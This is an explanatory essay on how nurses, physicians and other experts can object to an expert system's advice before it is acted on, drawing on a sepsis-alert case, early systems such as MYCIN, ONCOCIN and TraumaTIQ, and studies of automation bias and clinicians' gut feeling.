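# How a human expert can object to an expert system's advice before anyone acts on it

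## What it means to object to a system's advice before anyone acts

An expert system is software that recommends what to do in a specialist field. The name first referred to programs built from hand-written rules such as "if the patient has these signs, suspect this disease". It applies equally well to statistical scores that rank patients, defendants or borrowers by risk, and to language models that write recommendations in prose. Many of these systems only give advice, meaning a recommendation for one case, which a nurse, caseworker, judge or loan officer then carries out or doesn't. Sometimes that person, or a specialist consulted on the case, thinks the advice is wrong. What the expert can do before anyone acts depends on the software and at least as much on who in the organisation may halt the action, who has to listen to the objection and who decides.

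A case from a Nevada hospital shows most of what such an objection involves. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. By his account in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told him to put the woman in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Then Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Dialysis does the work of failing kidneys, and a patient who depends on it cannot easily clear a large amount of fluid. Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert,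 and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

An earlier version of the story, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), ends differently. In that version, the patient received fluids after the physician intervened, but slowly. Both versions seem to come from Hart's own account. The hospital would not discuss the case and said only that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the developer of the alert as unknown and dates the event only to "a few years" before February 2026.

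Whether Hart was right about the fluids is harder to settle than either article suggests. Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, reanalysed an American trial that had randomly assigned patients to restricted or liberal fluids. Among the dialysis patients, 9 of 44 on restricted fluids and 21 of 45 on liberal fluids died within 90 days, before being discharged home. The gap is large, but it comes from a small subgroup in an analysis done after the trial, and the researchers call the results hypothesis-generating. The patients with advanced kidney disease had also already received an average of about 1.8 litres each before the trial assigned them to a regime, so the comparison is much more relevant to what to do next than to whether to start fluids.

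Other evidence weakens Hart's case. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* cites many studies in which patients with kidney failure did no worse than others after the standard dose of 30 millilitres per kilogram. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit* reports that no prospective study has tested this treatment specifically in dialysis patients. So Hart had a good reason to stop and ask, but he did not have proof. He didn't need proof to object, because an objection is a claim that the advice *may* be wrong, made while there is still time to find out.

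Hart spoke up, refused to start the infusion, and explained why the patient's catheter meant the fluid could harm the lungs, all almost at once. An expert can easily do one of these without the others. Nurses often describe unease, the sense that something is wrong before they can say why. Melissa Beebe of UC Davis Health told Scientific American that a patient's skin may look or feel wrong to her. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, described patients who are visibly unwell although neither the laboratory results nor the monitor shows it. An organisation that accepts only reasoned arguments will miss observations like Beebe's. If it records objections but has no way to stop the action, the patient will get the fluid despite a warning like Hart's.

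### From the chart to the drip

Little is public about how the St. Rose alert works. Another American hospital group describes its own in Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a two-page guide for ward nurses, and the path from data to treatment is short:

1. Data entry: staff chart the patient's vital signs, test results and other findings.
2. Advice: when the chart holds at least two signs of body-wide inflammation and at least one sign of organ dysfunction, the software sends the nurse a "possible sepsis" alert.
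3. Human response: the nurse notifies the provider (a clinician with authority to direct treatment), asks for direction and documents having done so.
4. Action: the provider decides on treatment, and staff give it.

An expert can object at any point before the last step, but what they object to depends on the stage. At data entry, they may object that a number is wrong or that the chart omits something, such as a catheter. Once a sepsis alert has appeared, they may accept the data but reject the conclusion, because low blood pressure has other causes. Or they may accept the conclusion but reject the treatment for this patient.

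Hart objected to the treatment, but he does not dispute in either account that the woman might have sepsis. The software produced the flag, and the hospital's protocol called for the fluids in response. A form with a single box marked "alert incorrect" would not have let him record his objection.

On the Northern Light screen, a nurse can also easily respond to an alert without objecting to it. Clicking a red X clears the pop-up and keeps the same alert from coming back, and under the guide, the nurse doesn't have to give a reason. The system also accepts a documented "Not Indicated" reason, which is closer to an objection because it records someone's judgment.

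### Objection, hold, override and referral

An objection is an expert's recorded statement, made before anyone acts, that the advice may be wrong. A hold suspends the advised action while someone considers the objection. An override replaces the advice with the expert's own decision. A referral passes the disputed case to an adjudicator, who is another person or a panel with authority to decide it.

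By these definitions, Hart did not override anything, although the Scientific American article ends by praising nurses' willingness to override. He gave a spoken warning, and since neither article mentions a written record, even his objection was incomplete in the strict sense. His refusal worked as a hold. The referral happened by chance, because a physician was within earshot, and the physician then overrode the protocol.

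Each of the four can happen without the other three. A nurse can write an objection in the chart and still start the drip on time, so there is an objection but no hold. A hold can begin before anyone has written anything, as Hart's did, and it can end with the advice carried out unchanged. Northern Light's nurses refer every flagged patient to a provider, whether or not they disagree with the alert.

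Prescribers routinely override warnings without objecting to them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which primary-care providers overrode a warning about two interacting drugs. The reason they picked most often from a list, in 218 cases, was "will monitor as recommended". A provider who gives this reason accepts the warning and prescribes anyway. Providers typed their own explanation in only 18 cases. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides, nearly a third, to be inappropriate, so letting providers override a warning doesn't ensure that they think the decision through.

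Appeals, whistleblowing and requests for an explanation resemble objections but differ from them. If the fluids had harmed the patient, she or her family could have complained or appealed, but an appeal comes from the person affected and challenges a decision already made. A whistleblower goes outside the ordinary chain of command to report a practice, such as managers ignoring an alert that keeps recommending fluids for dialysis patients. That may protect later patients but will usually come too late for the current one. Someone who asks why an alert fired has not taken a position and may be satisfied by the answer.

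Disputes about whether to adopt a system are also different from objections to its advice. Beebe, who is also a union representative, asked UC Davis Health to formally discuss the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, before introducing it. She wanted to know how it would work on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond to it. Her questions were about the tool, and no particular patient's treatment depended on the answers. The hospital dropped the device after piloting it for about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

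### Four degrees of obligation

How freely an expert can object depends on how strictly the organisation requires staff to follow the system's advice. Under the loosest rules, staff may ignore it. Many medical alerts work this way. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes "soft stops", which usually require only that the user acknowledge the message before going on. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

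Under comply or explain, staff follow the advice unless they record a reason for departing from it. AHRQ (2025), the US government's agency for research on health care quality, notes that software often prompts clinicians for a reason when they decline a recommendation. Medicare's quality measure for sepsis, which checks hospitals' records for the 30 millilitres per kilogram of fluid, shows why the explanation matters. The Quality Reporting Center (2015), which answers hospitals' questions about the measure, told them that it was "not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their judgment. But the measure made no exception for patients with end-stage kidney disease, so a physician could apparently follow that guidance by giving less fluid, and the hospital would still fail the measure for that patient.

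Medicare changed this from January 2022 by accepting a smaller volume with a documented reason, as ICD10monitor's *Important Update* reports. The Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) requires the physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant who orders the fluid to record the volume and the reason together in one note or order. Acceptable reasons include renal failure and concern about fluid overload. The Center's *Updated Specifications Manual* (2026) announced further changes to the sepsis guidance in July 2026. Under the 2024 rule, a bedside nurse in Hart's position can't document the exception herself and has to persuade the physician.

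The next degree is referral only, where the expert cannot depart from the advice on their own but can take the case to someone who can. Some prescribing software, for example, blocks an order until the user has consulted a pharmacist or a medical specialist. In a locked system, the user cannot change the output. A later section discusses one example, Australia's home-care algorithm, which assessors may not override. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hard stop" both for alerts that prevent an action altogether and for alerts that let the user proceed only with a third party's override. The difference matters a great deal to an expert who objects, because the second kind of alert leaves a third party they can try to persuade.

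Hard stops also differ from Hart's protocol in that they forbid an action, whereas the protocol told staff to take one. Staff could create a hold under the protocol just by refusing, but an expert who objects to a hard stop needs the action to go ahead without further delay. AHRQ PSNet summarises a trial of a nearly hard stop against prescribing two particular drugs together. The stop prevented the combination much more successfully than a milder warning did, but the trial ended early because several patients had to wait for a drug they needed.

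A system's advice may be more binding in practice than in written policy. St. Rose's statement, read literally, describes advice that staff may set aside, but the charge nurse treated it as an order. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice, which suggests that its members do not take the written policy at face value.

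### Automation bias, and what an expert can learn of a system's reasons

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can persist despite contradictory information. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. If an alert never fires, an expert has nothing to object to, and a biased expert may not notice that the alert is missing.

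*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Nobody had ordered the radiologists to follow the suggestions, yet even the very experienced readers failed to rate more than half of these mammograms correctly. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not carry over to a working clinic.

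The charge nurse may have insisted because of automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in an emergency department. The charge nurse may equally have doubted the alert and followed the protocol because that was the job. Either would explain the insistence on the drip, but they need different remedies, because better checking doesn't help a person who has already checked and feels bound to comply.

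An expert who checks a system's advice will want to know why the system gave it, and the answer depends on how the software works. If the software follows rules, the reason can be exact. Nurses at Northern Light, for example, can open a flowsheet that lists the time of an alert and the parameters associated with it. The flowsheet doesn't show whether the rule suits the patient or what the rule's writers left out.

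A statistical score gives less information. It is typically an estimate of how often people with similar records had the outcome, sometimes with a list of the inputs that counted most, and it doesn't identify the cause in one patient. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American that such models mostly analyse electronic records, which often don't include how a patient walks or answers questions. The BioButton's alerts gave even less information. Beebe says they flagged changes in vital signs without specifics.

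Language models can give reasons in plain sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* counts this as a key strength because a physician can check the stated reasons against the case. But the same model generates those reasons, and they may not describe how it produced the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but acknowledges that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving users visual or written explanations does not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

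## Whether the system or the expert gives an opinion first

When Adam Hart objected to the fluids, he had to argue against a plan his supervisor had already accepted. Many experts will never object at all, and timidity is only one reason. An expert who reads the system's advice first may adopt it before working out what they would have done alone. They then have no disagreement to report, and they will be recorded as agreeing with the system.

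If the expert writes down a plan before seeing the system's advice, software can compare the two and reveal any disagreement, even if the expert is tired, deferential or unsure. If nobody objects, whichever came first, the plan or the advice, is usually followed.

Builders of medical expert systems tried both orders in the 1970s and 1980s. They started by having the system give its advice first, and switched mainly because physicians found it irritating to have to justify themselves.

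### Rejecting a conclusion in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, asked a physician questions about a patient with an infection, inferred the likely organisms from hand-written rules and recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a medical specialist reject MYCIN's conclusion and trace it back through the rules. Specialists had normally needed a programmer to correct such a system for them, because they usually knew nothing about programming.

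Davis prints a session in full. MYCIN had concluded that a patient with a bloodstream infection probably had *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The program then asked whether these identities were all correct. The specialist answered no, because *Pseudomonas* did not belong on the list and two other bacteria were missing. Offered a choice between tracking down the fault alone, being guided to it and leaving it for another day, the specialist chose guidance. The search went as follows:

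1. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had produced *Pseudomonas*. It applied to a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism whose broader category was unknown, and it gave the conclusion a weight of only 0.3, "weakly suggestive evidence".
2. The specialist accepted the rule but said that it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have been able to place the organism in a category, the Enterobacteriaceae.
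3. TEIRESIAS listed two rules that could have established that category and marked the condition on which each had failed. One of them, for example, required that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The specialist thought both rules were sound and that neither should have applied to this patient.
4. That left a missing rule. The specialist typed one in: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

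TEIRESIAS turned the specialist's two typed conditions into four, some of them wrong, and the specialist had to correct the translation.

The specialist objected that the program had the wrong bacterium, and the error turned out to be due to a missing rule. The specialist accepted every rule that TEIRESIAS displayed, so a form asking which rule was faulty would have had no right answer. But Davis had deliberately deleted the missing rule, which worked, because restoring it would show off many of the program's features. The session shows that the method can lead a specialist to a known fault, but not how often real objections would be resolved this easily.

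Davis also describes the specialist in this session as someone who runs MYCIN on a difficult case to challenge it, much as a teacher tests a student. A physician with a sick patient, by contrast, wants a treatment and may have no independent answer in mind when the program asks whether its conclusions are correct. Davis also assumed that MYCIN's method of reasoning was sound and that only its set of rules could be at fault. A specialist who thought the whole approach was unsuitable for the patient could not say so through TEIRESIAS.

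MYCIN itself gave physicians even less opportunity to contribute during an ordinary consultation. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by members of the Stanford group, explains that the program controlled the dialogue, so physicians could not volunteer information. They had to wait for a question about a point they already knew to be crucial. A nurse who had just seen a dialysis catheter could not have reported it unless the program asked. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built an addition called BAOBAB that accepted volunteered facts at the start, but it never worked well enough for the group to include it in MYCIN. The group never put MYCIN into routine patient care. A full consultation could take half an hour or an hour when the computer was busy, and physicians mostly seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics.

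### Why ONCOCIN's designers changed the order

The same group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, around a working clinic. From May 1981 it advised Stanford oncologists on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans, known as protocols. The oncologist examined the patient and then typed the findings into a screen that looked like the clinic's paper form. Meanwhile, a second program worked out a recommended treatment, which was usually ready by the time the oncologist finished typing. The oncologist could accept or change the recommendation. Training sessions stressed that the physician made the final decision.

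Changing a recommendation took more effort than accepting it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that the first version of the system requested a justification even for minor changes in dose, such as rounding to a pill size that was easier for the patient. The team's oncologists then set a range of insignificant changes for each drug, and the software stopped requesting reasons for changes within that range. It also began to recommend the dose from the previous visit whenever that dose was acceptable.

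The ranges dealt with trivial disagreements, but physicians still had to defend the serious ones. Gertner (1994) reports in *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal on medical decision support, that ONCOCIN's users had significant difficulty with having to justify their reasoning every time they wanted to override it. The designers responded with a critiquing version, in which the physician proposes a treatment first and the software comments on it (Langlotz and Shortliffe, 1983). Physicians could then depart from a protocol without going through what Gertner calls an "irritating override procedure".

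So the designers changed the order to make the system acceptable, and revealing disagreements seems to have been a side benefit. But the two are closely connected. When only physicians who disagree have to type an explanation, a busy physician with mild doubts has a reason to accept the advice and move on. Disagreeing takes no extra typing at that stage if every physician has to enter a plan.

### Responsibility without authority

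David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, thought designers were wrong to treat physicians' resistance as a problem of acceptance. His 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* analyses a hypothetical computer consultant that controls data gathering, produces a solution and leaves the user to accept or override it. The user's two jobs are to fetch data for the machine and to filter out its bad answers.

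The user is responsible for the outcome and nominally has the authority to override the system, but Woods doubted that this authority was real. He saw a great danger that users whose only practical options were to accept or reject the advice would do the same thing every time. Some would always reject it, perhaps after finding or inventing grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others would never override it, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too severe. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double-bind. Either way, the user's response no longer depends on the case, so the organisation cannot use it to judge whether the advice was good.

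A physician who refers a patient to a human specialist generally hands over authority and responsibility together, but a computer consultant may take over the decision in practice while the user is still held responsible for it. Woods cites earlier observations of this double-bind among users of simpler decision aids and operators of newly automated equipment, including a study of a steel mill. His own consultant was imaginary, though, and he left readers to judge how closely the systems of the day resembled it. He makes a good case that the danger exists but does not measure how many users it affects.

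Woods quotes a proposal to win physicians' acceptance of a system by letting them enter the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. A physician could type "dialysis catheter" into such a system and receive the same advice as before. The entry might make the physician feel heard, and it would leave a note, but it could not affect the treatment unless another person read it.

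Woods also asked how well people can pick out a system's mistakes. He suggested treating this as a signal detection problem, like a radar operator's task of telling aircraft from noise. Performance then depends on sensitivity, which is how well the person distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. It also depends on the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before rejecting a solution, given the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting it. Two nurses with equal sensitivity could therefore object at very different rates if only one works where a mistaken objection leads to discipline. Training might improve that nurse's sensitivity without producing many more objections.

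According to Woods, very little was known in 1985 about what affects this ability, but he cited mathematical models of an automatic monitor followed by a human decision maker. In these models, the pair could do better or worse than the machine alone, depending on how readily the monitor raised an alarm and on the human's workload. The models support treating the machine's output as one piece of evidence for the person to weigh with their own, rather than as an answer to approve or reject.

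### How a critiquing system works

A conventional expert system takes in a description of a problem and produces a solution. A critiquing system takes in the description together with the user's proposed solution, and it produces comments. Gertner describes how this worked in ONCOCIN:

1. The software works out its own treatment plan from the patient's data but does not display it.
2. It prompts the physician to enter a plan.
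3. It breaks the physician's plan into a hierarchy of parts and compares it with its own, step by step.
4. It lists the significant differences and asks whether the physician would like any of them explained.
5. For each difference the physician selects, it shows an English translation of the rule behind its conclusion. The physician can then ask about the facts that support the rule.

The physician may keep the plan or change it. Parts on which the two plans agree do not come up at all.

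Suppose a physician treating Hart's patient had used a critiquing system built on the standard sepsis protocol, and had entered dopamine but no fluids. The software would have listed the missing fluids as a difference from the protocol. The physician could then have checked the protocol's reasoning and seen that it did not account for dialysis. The software would not have detected the catheter, but it would have drawn attention to the one part of the plan where the catheter mattered.

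If the physician had entered the full dose of fluids, the two plans would have matched and the software would not have commented. Critiquing shows only where the system differs from whoever enters the plan, so it misses any mistake they both make. It would also have missed Hart's disagreement unless someone had asked him, as well as the physician, what he would do. An organisation that wants to hear from the nurse at the bedside therefore has to decide whose plan the software will compare with its own.

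Some critiquing systems don't need a complete plan of their own. Perry Miller's ATTENDING, the first program described as one, reviewed plans for anaesthesia. Miller chose critiquing because anaesthetists often have several acceptable ways to treat the same patient, and the best choice may depend on their own experience or on details that are hard to put into a program. ATTENDING assessed the risks of the proposed technique given the patient's medical problems. It then produced a short prose commentary that approved some choices and suggested alternatives to others. Under this approach, departing from the program's preferred technique was not necessarily an error.

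According to Gertner, Miller also worried that if a program told physicians the "right" thing to do, some would take the advice too literally, without evaluating it carefully, while others would become frustrated and stop using the program. Woods expected much the same two outcomes from the double-bind, but attributed them to the user's position, whereas Miller attributed them to the way the program gave advice.

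Anaesthesia suited ATTENDING because its decisions are fairly independent. How an anaesthetist inserts a breathing tube has little to do with which drug puts the patient to sleep, so a program can assess each choice separately. Severe injuries are harder because the best way to handle one stab wound may depend on what the patient's other wounds require, and the order of the steps also matters.

TraumAID, a system developed at the University of Pennsylvania for penetrating injuries to the chest and abdomen, originally displayed a recommended plan and updated it as information arrived. This worked as long as the physician followed the plan. But a physician who decided against it was, in Gertner's words, "in effect, on his own". The system kept recommending its original approach and could not help with the one the physician had chosen, just when a second opinion might have been most useful.

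Gertner therefore built TraumaTIQ, a critiquing interface for TraumAID, and modelled it on a conversation between colleagues. For example, an inexperienced surgeon orders a CT scan for a patient who is bleeding from a gunshot wound in the abdomen. A senior physician interrupts to say that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upward. To produce a comment like this, TraumaTIQ infers the surgeon's goals from the actions ordered, compares them with TraumAID's plan, estimates how much each discrepancy matters and describes the important ones in a few sentences.

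Many procedures in trauma care need equipment or a trip to another room, which leaves time for an objection between the order and the procedure. The surgeon can still cancel the order during that time, so a comment that arrives then can change the treatment without anyone having to formally suspend it.

### How much a critique catches

A critique is useful only if it raises the differences that matter and omits the rest. In an evaluation that Gertner reports, expert judges compared TraumAID's plans with the care that 97 patients had received. They rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plan unacceptable in 4. Common faults in the physicians' care included risky tests without good justification, missing treatments and delays in urgent steps. These results support checking a physician's plan against the software's, but the physician must be free to reject the resulting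 comments, since some would have come from the four unacceptable plans.

*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1996), a dissertation, compared TraumaTIQ's comments on 97 actual treatment plans with those of three trauma experts. TraumaTIQ produced 48.3 per cent of the comments that only one expert had made and 70.27 per cent of those that two or more had made. It was more likely to raise a problem when experts agreed on it, but it still missed nearly three in ten of the problems that at least two experts had raised, so the absence of a comment does not show that a plan is sound.

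These two percentages measure how much of the experts' criticism the software reproduced. They do not measure how often it commented where no expert saw a problem, and a critiquing program that does this too often will be as unwelcome as the first version of ONCOCIN. They also do not show whether a surgeon in the middle of a resuscitation would have read the comments and changed the treatment.

HyperCritic reviewed the treatment of high blood pressure using patients' computerised records. When its developer compared it with eight physicians reading the same records, it made fewer comments than they did, but its comments corresponded well with their opinions.

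Some systems are designed to withhold certain comments. Gertner wanted TraumaTIQ to leave out anything the physician already knew and any difference that was only a matter of preference. ONCOCIN's dose ranges had a similar purpose. But whoever sets such a threshold decides which disagreements nobody will discuss. ONCOCIN's team had oncologists set its ranges, which was sensible because a programmer would not have known when a dose reduced for convenience would weaken the treatment. Even a well-chosen threshold can fail in an unusual patient, for whom a normally trivial difference is dangerous.

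### The cost in time, and the risk of anchoring

Asking for the expert's plan first takes time. When ONCOCIN gave its advice first, the physician needed five to seven minutes at the terminal per visit, although the system replaced a form that the physician would otherwise have filled in by hand. In the critiquing version, the physician also had to enter a plan and then select the differences to discuss. Gertner called this process somewhat awkward and time-consuming. She thought it might be acceptable before a planned course of chemotherapy but not while a patient needed urgent attention.

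TraumaTIQ avoids most of the extra work by inferring the plan from the surgeon's orders. This should add little work in any workplace where experts already enter their decisions into a computer. However, the program may infer the wrong purpose for an order, because a scan can serve several goals and the program has an incomplete picture of the case. The surgeon then has to spend time on a comment about a plan they never had.

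Regularly working out their own plans takes physicians time, but it may also give them useful practice. Woods points out that an expert needs some skill to recognise a bad solution, and that people keep such skills by using them. Physicians who only approve the computer's plans may gradually lose the ability to tell when one is wrong. Woods raises this as an open question, by analogy with operators who have to take over when automated controls break down.

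The other worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first opinion. Physicians who have committed to a plan may defend it against a critique that they would have accepted as advice. Gertner notes that researchers have found the errors of judgment that lead to a poor first plan even among surgeons, and suggests that physicians may jump to a diagnosis that comes easily to mind and omit relevant tests. Woods describes a related problem, fixation, in which people stop considering alternatives too early. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether a machine that offers its own solution would widen the search or narrow it further.

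Either order can therefore anchor the expert, but the consequences differ. Physicians anchored to their own plan still receive a list of differences and have to look at it before going ahead, even if they dismiss it. If they are anchored to the system's advice instead, their plan matches it, and a later comparison shows no differences to discuss. For an organisation that mainly wants to detect disagreement, anchoring to the physician's own plan is the more acceptable risk. An organisation that mainly wants the best possible decision would also need to know how often physicians dismiss correct critiques, which the ratings of TraumaTIQ's comments don't measure.

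Woods also objected that having users work out their own solution and compare it with the machine's is redundant rather than diverse. Two identical pumps protect against a random breakdown but not against a design flaw they share. Likewise, a physician and a program that apply the sepsis protocol to the same chart will both miss a catheter that nobody has recorded. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from different information or a different way of thinking about the problem.

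Woods supported this with studies of people who asked human advisers for help with a computer system. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and offered a solution with little explanation. The solution usually fixed a problem, but often not the one the person had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the person shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that good advice answers questions such as what side effects a step would have, or what must be in place before it can work.

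The objection is strongest against a system that only shows two finished answers side by side. Woods himself listed programs that critique a user's plan among the promising alternatives to his hypothetical consultant, because they can warn of a side effect or remind the user of a forgotten requirement. For Hart's patient, a warning that large volumes of fluid can harm someone with kidney failure would have been more useful than a note that the physician's plan differed from the protocol.

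He was less hopeful about the double-bind, which he thought would persist even if users worked out their own solution first. Suppose a hospital blames any physician who departs from the system's advice and whose patient then does badly. Entering a plan first shows the disagreement on the screen, but it also gives the hospital a record of the departure. A physician who understands this may change the plan to match the advice as soon as the differences appear, or may learn to enter whatever the system is likely to recommend.

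## How unease is put on record

Critiquing software compares the system's plan with the expert's, so it works only if the expert has a plan. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may have no plan and no reason to give. Before an organisation designs a form for recording her unease, it has to decide whether that unease is evidence.

Researchers have usually tested clinicians' unease by asking them whether they feel that something is wrong and then following the patients. These studies measure how well a worried clinician spots a sick patient, which isn't quite the same as spotting bad advice. The two are closest when the software has produced no alert, because a nurse who worries about the patient is then disagreeing with the software, even if she doesn't think of it that way. There is much less evidence on nurses who feel uneasy about a treatment that the software recommends.

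### Doctors' gut feeling about sick children

Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) looked at children whom doctors had examined and judged not to be severely ill. The doctors missed six cases of serious illness. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors influencing the timing of admission to hospital*, they could have caught two of the six by acting on every gut feeling that something was wrong, but this would have led to 44 false alarms. The most likely triggers for the feeling were a history of convulsions, a worried parent and the child's appearance.

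There were 22 false alarms for each sick child caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. A second look before the child goes home takes a few minutes, but a trip to hospital is a much greater burden. With only six missed cases, one child more or fewer would change the result considerably.

A larger study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), was less encouraging. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 general practices in England. After examining each child, the clinician answered yes or no to the statement "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". Clinicians answered yes for 1,706 children, about one in five. Only 78 of the 8,394 went into hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, so at least 95 per cent of the gut feelings were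 not followed by such an admission. After adjustment for other factors, gut feeling was not associated with admission or with a return visit for a worsening illness.

The feeling may still be useful. The clinicians had just filled in a detailed record of the child's symptoms and signs, which explained much of what they felt. Crackling sounds in the chest, for example, multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by more than 14. The adjusted result therefore shows that gut feeling added little to a record more thorough than most charts. The clinicians also prescribed antibiotics and referred children to hospital more often when they had a gut feeling. If that care helped, some of those children recovered because of it, which would make the gut feeling look less accurate than it was.

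*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also reports that a clinician's worry had limited prognostic value, especially when it came from paediatric residents, who are still training, rather than their seniors. A clinician's impression that the illness would pass on its own was more informative, and predicted the absence of serious bacterial infection. A form with only a "worried" box loses this information, because an empty box may mean that the expert felt reassured or never considered the question.

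### Nurses' worry on hospital wards

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four units of a Mayo Clinic hospital to score their worry about every patient at the start of each shift and whenever that worry changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 expressed increasing worry or certainty that the patient was. The nurses did not have to explain their scores, which stayed on paper forms outside the medical record. The scores covered 31,159 patient-shifts.

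The researchers counted a score of 3 or 4 as a possible deterioration, and also a score of 2 if the nurse had asked for a bedside visit. This gave them 492 cases. Three reviewers read each patient's records without knowing the score. They confirmed a case if at least two of them thought the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician's assessment. They confirmed 380 of the 492, or 77 per cent. The rate was 68 per cent for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent for the rest.

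Transfers to intensive care give a stricter test. The risk of transfer was 0.15 per cent per patient-day at baseline, 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8 per cent after a score of 4. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much a sign should shift the odds, was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone. (The paper's discussion mistakenly attaches the figure of 40 to scores of 3 or more.) A score of 4 was a very strong signal, but about 94 in 100 patients with that score did not go to intensive care within a day. The 77 per cent and the 5.8 per cent are compatible because many patients who deteriorate can be treated on the ward.

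Both figures have weaknesses. Nurses who raised a score to 4 called a provider 98 per cent of the time, and a call from a worried nurse can itself lead to a transfer. Worry may therefore look more accurate here than it was, the reverse of the problem in the study of coughing children. The reviewers looked only at cases where a nurse had worried, so their 77 per cent leaves out patients whose decline no nurse noticed.

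Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest that nurses do better than family doctors because they observe patients repeatedly and get quick feedback, the conditions under which people learn to recognise patterns. A ward nurse sees the same patient for hours and often finds out the same day whether the worry was justified, while a family doctor may see the child only once. If this explanation is right, some experts' unease deserves less weight than others'. A loan officer, for example, never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid, so her instinct about the next applicant has had little chance to improve.

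Unease is also easier to use when nurses have words for it. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on what triggers nurses' worry, hoping to help nurses express it. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* lists the nine indicators in the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score: breathing, circulation, rigors (violent shivering), mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's own feelings and the nurse's subjective observations. A nurse can tick "unexpected course" well before she could defend a diagnosis. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that a worry checklist could help identify surgical patients with complications even on wards with wireless monitors. It recommends regular evaluations by nurses,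 partly to guard against relying too much on the technology.

### Inferring concern from the way nurses chart

Nurses already record many of their concerns in comments beside the readings they enter. Other staff rarely look at these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain of Clinical Expertise*. Electronic charts also have no equivalent of the coloured sheet that a nurse could once put at the front of a paper chart.

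An early warning system called CONCERN infers nurses' worry from their charting, so they don't have to file anything extra. Its designers assumed that worried nurses watch a patient more closely and that this leaves a pattern in what they document. The software uses machine learning and language processing to detect such patterns, then shows the care team which patients may be at risk.

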